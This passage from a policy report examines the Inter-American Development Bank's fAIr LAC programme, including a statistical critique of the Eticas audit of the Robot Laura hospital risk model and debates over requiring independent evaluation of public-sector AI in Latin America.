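| Men 40–59 | 15.2% | 25.8% | 56.9% (58 of 102) | 3.3% (2 of 60) |
| Women 40–59 | 8.6% | 18.8% | 42.1% (48 of 114) | 7.7% (4 of 52) |
| Men 60+ | 19.2% | 35.9% | 50.3% (146 of 290) | 5.8% (9 of 155) |
| Women 60+ | 17.5% | 36.7% | 45.3% (116 of 256) | 4.9% (6 of 122) |

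Laura flagged about 1.8 times as many patients as died among men, and 2.1 times as many among women. The audit report gives these ratios as "double and triple", which is too high. Laura flagged any patient with a score above 0.069, so an alert meant that the risk was worth attention, not that death was likely. A low cut-off produces more false alarms but misses fewer patients. Eticas wrote in 2021 that the company might have intended this trade-off, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard called it deliberate in 2026.

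A better test is calibration, which is how closely a score matches the real risk. If the scores are well calibrated, about 5% of patients with a score of 0.05 will die. Laura's scores were too high for both sexes. The fit was worst in the middle of the range, where men and women also differed most. For women aged 18 to 39, the scores moved further from the actual death rate as they rose.

The share of alerts that proved right, known as the positive predictive value, was 67.9% for men aged 18 to 39 and 39.3% for women of the same age. Eticas divided each group's value by that of men aged 60 and over, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The ratio was 1.35 for young men and 0.78 for young women, both outside that range. Eticas took this as a sign that Laura might be underestimating the risk to young women.

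That reading is probably wrong. A low share of correct alerts means more false alarms among the patients flagged, which is closer to overestimating their risk. Most of the gap also arises because fewer young women died. Among patients who survived, Laura wrongly flagged 9 of 123 young men (7.3%) and 17 of 205 young women (8.3%), nearly the same rate. When deaths are rarer in one group, false alarms make up a larger share of its alerts even if the false alarm rate is the same.

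Missed deaths are the right measure for detecting underestimated risk, but there were very few of them. Laura missed one death among young women and one among young men. The rates differ because 12 young women died, compared with 20 young men. Women aged 40 to 59 were also outside the accepted range, at 1.32, with four missed deaths out of 52. One fewer would have brought them down to 0.99. These results justify collecting more data, but they are weak evidence that Laura underestimates younger women's risk.

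The audit also counted an alert as a false alarm if it brought a nurse to the bedside and the patient survived. This could happen because the hospital was using Laura at the time. Records of discharges and deaths do not distinguish those successes from real mistakes.

### Recommendations and independence

Eticas recommended that the company:

- warn hospital staff that Laura underestimates risk for women aged 18 to 39;
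- recalibrate the model, especially around the cut-off, and check the effect on each group;
- monitor groups with few patients, and possibly add an alert when the system meets one;
- give staff and patients a plain description of the model, its data and its errors;
- tighten access to the system, log who uses it, encrypt data and reduce the risk of identifying patients from bed numbers.

The first of these goes beyond the evidence. It would be more accurate to tell staff that about six in ten alerts for these women ended in discharge, and that too few of the women died at the hospital to estimate how often Laura misses a death. The advice on recalibration and privacy is sounder.

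Nothing published shows that the company adopted any of the recommendations. A post on the IDB health blog says that the company volunteered for the audit and that the results informed its team about improvements, but the post lists no changes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard record only that the company received the recommendations.

Eticas had helped the IDB develop an ethics framework in 2018 and 2019 and had screened AI projects for the bank during the pandemic. Its founder, Galdon Clavell, had advised fAIr LAC, and Aránguiz Villagrán thanked the firm for early discussions of the audit guide. Eticas sells audits, so it had reason to find problems that made them look worthwhile, but it also had reason not to upset the bank that hired it.

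The firm's 2026 paper calls the audit "second-party" in its text and "third-party" in a table. In Aránguiz Villagrán's guide, a third-party auditor is an outsider who judges a system only by its results, while a second-party auditor is a supplier, client or contractor with access to the system's server. The Laura audit doesn't fit either definition neatly, because Eticas worked for the IDB and used records the company chose to share. The report gives the counts behind its percentages, so readers can check its conclusions themselves.

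### What a self-assessment could have found

A team could have reached some of the findings without patient records, by answering a questionnaire candidly. It could have noticed that a bed number does little to hide a patient's identity, that staff did not know how accuracy varied between groups, and that the model predicted death although hospitals used it to detect deterioration.

The worksheet also has questions about which groups need protection and what biases the data might contain. A team could have named women or older patients as groups to watch, but it could have learned the share of correct alerts or the calibration only by comparing predictions with outcomes. GobLab has since built a tool for that kind of measurement. IndiceLatam's *Ethical Algorithms* describes it as a test of statistical bias and fairness for systems in Chile's public sector. The IDB had no formal role in that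 phase of the work but planned to keep supporting it through fAIr LAC.

In April 2026 the IDB invited consulting firms to rebuild fAIr LAC 3S, the online version of its questionnaire for start-ups, according to ConnectAmericas' *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool "fAIr LAC 3S"* (2026). The new version would use generative AI to write personalised recommendations based on fAIr LAC's accumulated knowledge. It would also build a profile of each company from its answers to track its "ethical maturity" over time. The winning firm would test the tool with real companies for a month and then support it for a year.

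The work is part of IDB Lab's *RAI for Growth in LAC* (2024), a project in Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay with a planned budget of $2.75 million. The tender notice does not require companies to submit test results or have their answers checked independently, so the AI would base its advice on whatever a company chose to report about itself.

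## Her proposals for governing AI and data, and what followed

Pombo and her co-authors did not expect questionnaires like this one to govern AI on their own. In the technical note, Cabrol and colleagues made them part of a wider scheme, which they adapted from a 2017 paper by Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida. The scheme has three layers:

- a technical layer of development guides, checklists and technical standards;
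- an ethical layer of criteria and principles, for which fAIr LAC uses the OECD's;
- a social and legal layer of norms, regulation and legislation.

The note's example of an emergency department shows why a government needs all three. Software sets the order in which doctors see patients, and one patient dies waiting. A checklist might have exposed the fault earlier, and under the OECD principles somebody should be accountable. But only the law can determine whether the hospital, the developer or a company that rents out the software is accountable, and who compensates the family.

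### From guides to binding law

fAIr LAC planned guides on three subjects: whether a system is necessary and proportionate, how to govern its data, and how to test its fairness. Social-sector specialists at the IDB and outside experts would apply the first test to the network's own pilots. Standards would come with more outside control. An independent body would approve each standard, and a certifier would check that a system met it. Cabrol and colleagues hoped that companies would want the certificate because it would set them apart from competitors.

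Binding law was the long-term goal. Work on all the instruments could go on in parallel, but fAIr LAC started with self-regulation because industry moves faster than governments.

Cabrol and colleagues conceded that voluntary checks are a poor way to restrain a company that profits from skipping them. But they set no date for moving on to standards or law, and no test for deciding when voluntary checks had failed.

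### Linking records and protecting data

Governments also need usable data, but in Latin America they often hold it in separate systems. Pombo worked on this problem before fAIr LAC published anything, co-writing the 2019 interoperability guide *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales*. In the passage that Cabrol and colleagues quote, the guide calls for information that is available to authorised staff and is "accurate, complete, necessary and sufficient". Governments also need a legal framework that protects privacy.

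With linked records, a family might not have to prove its income separately to the school-meals office and the benefits office. But linking also makes it easier to score people. The child-welfare system that Eticas audited drew on education and criminal records. A parent who enrols a child in school probably doesn't expect the enrolment to feed a monthly risk score. The most important word in the guide's list is therefore "necessary", because officials can cite it as a reason to leave some records unlinked.

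In the technical note, Cabrol and colleagues also raised a concern about who ends up controlling data. A product with more users collects more data, improves, and attracts still more users, until one company dominates. They suggested that public services could avoid this through open data and "data trusts", which set common terms for handling information.

Legal protection has remained patchy. Vargas and Muente Kunigami (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group*, reported that by January 2025, 17 of the IDB's 26 borrowing countries had passed personal data laws, but only five had specific provisions on automated decisions. Some countries had not set up the authorities their laws required. Vargas and Muente Kunigami recommended that governments publish non-sensitive data openly and control access to the rest.

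### Clear rules and investment

Pombo also made an economic argument for regulating AI. In her April 2023 interview with Gadgerss, she said that unclear rules deter investment.

Later IDB publications make much the same case. Vargas and Muente Kunigami wrote that regulation can encourage innovation if it is flexible and makes markets more certain. Levy Yeyati's technical note for the bank, *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), went further and described regulation as "innovation's foundation", as quoted in CaribMag Plus' news report *IDB* (2026).

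The argument is sound, but it supports clear laws, not necessarily strict ones. A law could clearly allow agencies to score families without telling them, and investors might like it, but the families would still need protection.

### From the Social Sector Department to the whole bank

The bank presented fAIr LAC+ in November 2023 at the annual meeting of the region's e-government leaders. The IDB (2023) offered governments help with writing regulation, testing it in sandboxes, training officials and managing the risks of AI projects. It also promised a network of research centres and more programmes for start-ups. fAIr LAC had begun with social services, but the new phase was for any part of government that wanted to use AI.

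The people in charge also changed. The bank's catalogue entry for the AI framework, dated 17 January 2025, credits it to Vargas and Muente Kunigami and lists two divisions, one for the institutional capacity of the state and one for competitiveness, technology and innovation. It does not list the Social Sector Department, where Pombo had coordinated fAIr LAC. She and Cabrol are among the framework's 25 named contributors, but nothing shows who wrote which part. Muente Kunigami was also deputy leader of a 2025 IDB project to advance AI in the region, *Apoyo al Avance de la IA en América Latina y el Caribe*, under Miguel Porrúa, who coordinates the bank's work on data and digital government.

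The framework has three pillars: institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. It makes fAIr LAC+ the mechanism for coordinating AI work across the IDB Group. fAIr LAC's two original jobs appear under the headings "Do More" (computing power, data and skills) and "Do Better" (fair and responsible use).

Vargas and Muente Kunigami also drew lessons from the bank's AI projects, including one relevant to self-regulation. Companies developing AI products often had to choose between ethical principles and competitiveness, and struggled to be fair and accountable while making a profit.

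### Certification through industry

Certification was to follow self-regulation, and IDB Lab has begun work on it through *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* (RAI for Growth), a project that also covers the new start-up questionnaire. The IDB describes three strands of work: tools, certification and measurement; skills; and public trust. Adigital, a Spanish trade association for the digital economy, contributes its expertise.

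Vargas and Muente Kunigami mention a recently approved IDB Lab project for an "industry-led certification standard", which is probably this one. A trade association can help write a standard and leave certification to someone independent, but companies that help write a standard have an interest in making it easy to meet. The 2020 scheme guarded against this by having both an independent body to approve the standard and an outside certifier. The new standard will need both to be worth much to the public.

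### The 2026 model for governments

*Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* (Martorell and Porrúa, 2026) turned the bank's approach into instructions for governments. Pep Martorell is a former associate director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The paper begins with a criticism in a regional AI index that Latin America has "much planning and little action". Many countries had strategies, but few had set aside money or written detailed plans to carry them out.

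They advise a government to create a national AI office with its own staff and a protected budget. Within two to three months, it should issue basic rules on documentation, risk and impact assessment, and choose no more than three to five pilots for the coming year. A chief data officer should name someone responsible for data in each participating agency and set terms for sharing records.

| | 2020 technical note | 2026 reference model |
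|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use AI | Test of necessity and proportionality, with no threshold | Committees weigh benefits and risks case by case, including whether a pilot should go into full use |
| Assessment and audit | Planned guides, standards and certification | A simplified procedure, above all for systems that affect rights, benefits or security |
| Explaining results | General OECD principle | Detailed explanations for automated decisions in social services, simpler ones for internal analysis |
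| Stopping a system | AI may be unsuitable for some problems | Committees can suspend, change or withdraw a system |
| Generative AI | Not covered | Covered, including errors, privacy, cost and reliance on foreign suppliers |
| Legal force | None until governments legislate | None until governments adopt it |

The biggest improvement is that someone now has to make specific decisions. A committee might have to judge whether the data represent the people concerned, or whether a supplier allows enough scrutiny. The committee can also withdraw a system, whereas fAIr LAC's checklist for project directors didn't include the option of dropping a project. But Martorell and Porrúa don't specify who should carry out the audits or whether the public should see the results.

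Their advice on generative AI is useful but incomplete. They consider invented answers unacceptable in critical services such as legal advice and medical diagnosis. They suggest having a person review the output before any final decision, or having the software draw its answers from official documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Review before a decision doesn't protect people who never apply. If a chatbot wrongly tells a mother that she doesn't qualify for a benefit and she believes it, there will be no decision for an official to review. Using official documents makes such mistakes less likely, but the chatbot's answers can still get the rules wrong.

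They also warn that a chatbot serving millions of people can end up costing more to run than to build, because each question to a large language model takes much more computing than a query to older analytical software. To keep sensitive information under national control, they recommend considering open models that a government can inspect and run on its own machines. They point to Latam-GPT, a regional project led from Chile.

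Martorell and Porrúa support their case with seven government success stories. In Buenos Aires, for example, the PROMETEA system cut the time needed to draft some legal documents from 90 minutes to about one. The examples show faster work, savings or satisfied users, but Martorell and Porrúa give no error rates or independent evaluations for any of them.

### Should funders require evaluation?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think this lack of evidence is the central problem. They cite 234 documented public-sector algorithms in Latin America, 60% of them designed in the past four years, often with no public record of whether they are still in use. But they count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia combined.

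The second number is hard to reconstruct. Eticas carried out thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, and Chile's GobLab has assessed more than a dozen public systems, so counting each system separately would bring the total to more than twenty. A stricter count leaves only three published audits of deployed systems in Latin America in the paper. One is the Robot Laura audit, and another found contaminated training data in a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina. On either count, the great majority of the 234 have had no published outside examination.

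In the third case, also from Argentina, the legal layer gave outsiders a kind of access that no self-assessment would have given them. After civil-society groups challenged facial recognition in Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations. The law allowed the authorities to use the system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but the examinations showed that they had searched for more than 15,000 others. In 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional.

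Courts see few such cases, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard look to development banks and foundations, which can attach terms to their money. They want funders to:

- require independent evaluation, in proportion to a system's power over people, and pay for it from the project's budget;
- measure effects on people, with help from affected communities;
- add AI risk to their existing vetting and impact evaluations;
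- secure publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings;
- pay for evaluation tools that do not depend on a single supplier.

Their best evidence that such conditions work comes from medicine. Among large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials, 57% reported positive results before researchers had to register trials in advance, and 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but such a large fall suggests registration made it harder to hide disappointing results. The paper also cites New York City as a warning about weak enforcement. The city requires bias audits of hiring software, yet fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one.

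Eticas sells audits, so it would gain from such a requirement. That is a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but the evaluations are missing either way.

### The case against slowing adoption

The IDB's best reply is that delay also harms people. Martorell and Porrúa argue that demanding full and immediate compliance with every principle can slow or block systems that would do a lot of good, especially in countries with few specialists. Some of the most capable generative models produce results that cannot be fully explained, and checking for discrimination takes skills that many public agencies lack. Martorell and Porrúa want safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as human supervision, limits on use and periodic audits.

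Vargas and Muente Kunigami add a broader economic concern, citing research on 25 technologies over two centuries which found that differences in how intensively countries used them explain nearly 75% of today's gaps in income per person. They also cite studies finding that European privacy law hurt company profits, particularly at smaller firms.

This is a good argument against copying the heaviest rules from richer countries. It is much weaker against Galdon Clavell and Magaard's proposal, because an audit requires someone to find out how often a system is wrong and for whom, which is possible even if the system is imperfect or not fully explainable. The research on technology shows that falling behind is costly, but it doesn't show that evaluations cause countries to fall behind.

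Martorell and Porrúa expect oversight to make adoption easier in the medium term. They report that Canada and Chile issued practical guides to algorithmic assessment before wider policies. Both countries then introduced systems in employment, social security and transport without major regulatory objections, according to their account. They also blame unclear criteria for delays between pilot and full use. A standard evaluation, with costs and deadlines set in advance, would remove some of that uncertainty.

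A more serious obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that people will develop the skills once there is paid demand for them, which is plausible, but training takes time. Suddenly requiring an evaluation for every project could leave governments waiting or send most of the work to firms in Europe and the United States. It would make more sense to start with systems that affect benefits, medical care or child protection, and to leave tools such as an office chatbot that finds meeting rooms until later.

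### What the bank requires now

The IDB Group already sets some conditions. According to Vargas and Muente Kunigami, IDB Lab assesses the risks of potential beneficiaries' AI systems and bases its compliance requirements on the result. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas designed an ethics screening during the pandemic, which the bank kept as a standing internal tool. These checks put more pressure on applicants than a voluntary questionnaire does, but neither is an independent evaluation with published results.

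The IDB does not appear to have a general rule requiring independent evaluation of AI in its loans to governments, though individual contracts could require it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major development funder that makes such evaluation a binding condition. The bank has long attached other conditions to its loans. Its lending policies include an environmental and social framework, and its older safeguards covered matters such as involuntary resettlement.

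Martorell and Porrúa already recommend impact assessment and audits for systems that affect people's rights or benefits, so a loan condition would not need new principles. The bank could require both for the systems it finances, along with an independent auditor and a published report, which their model lacks.
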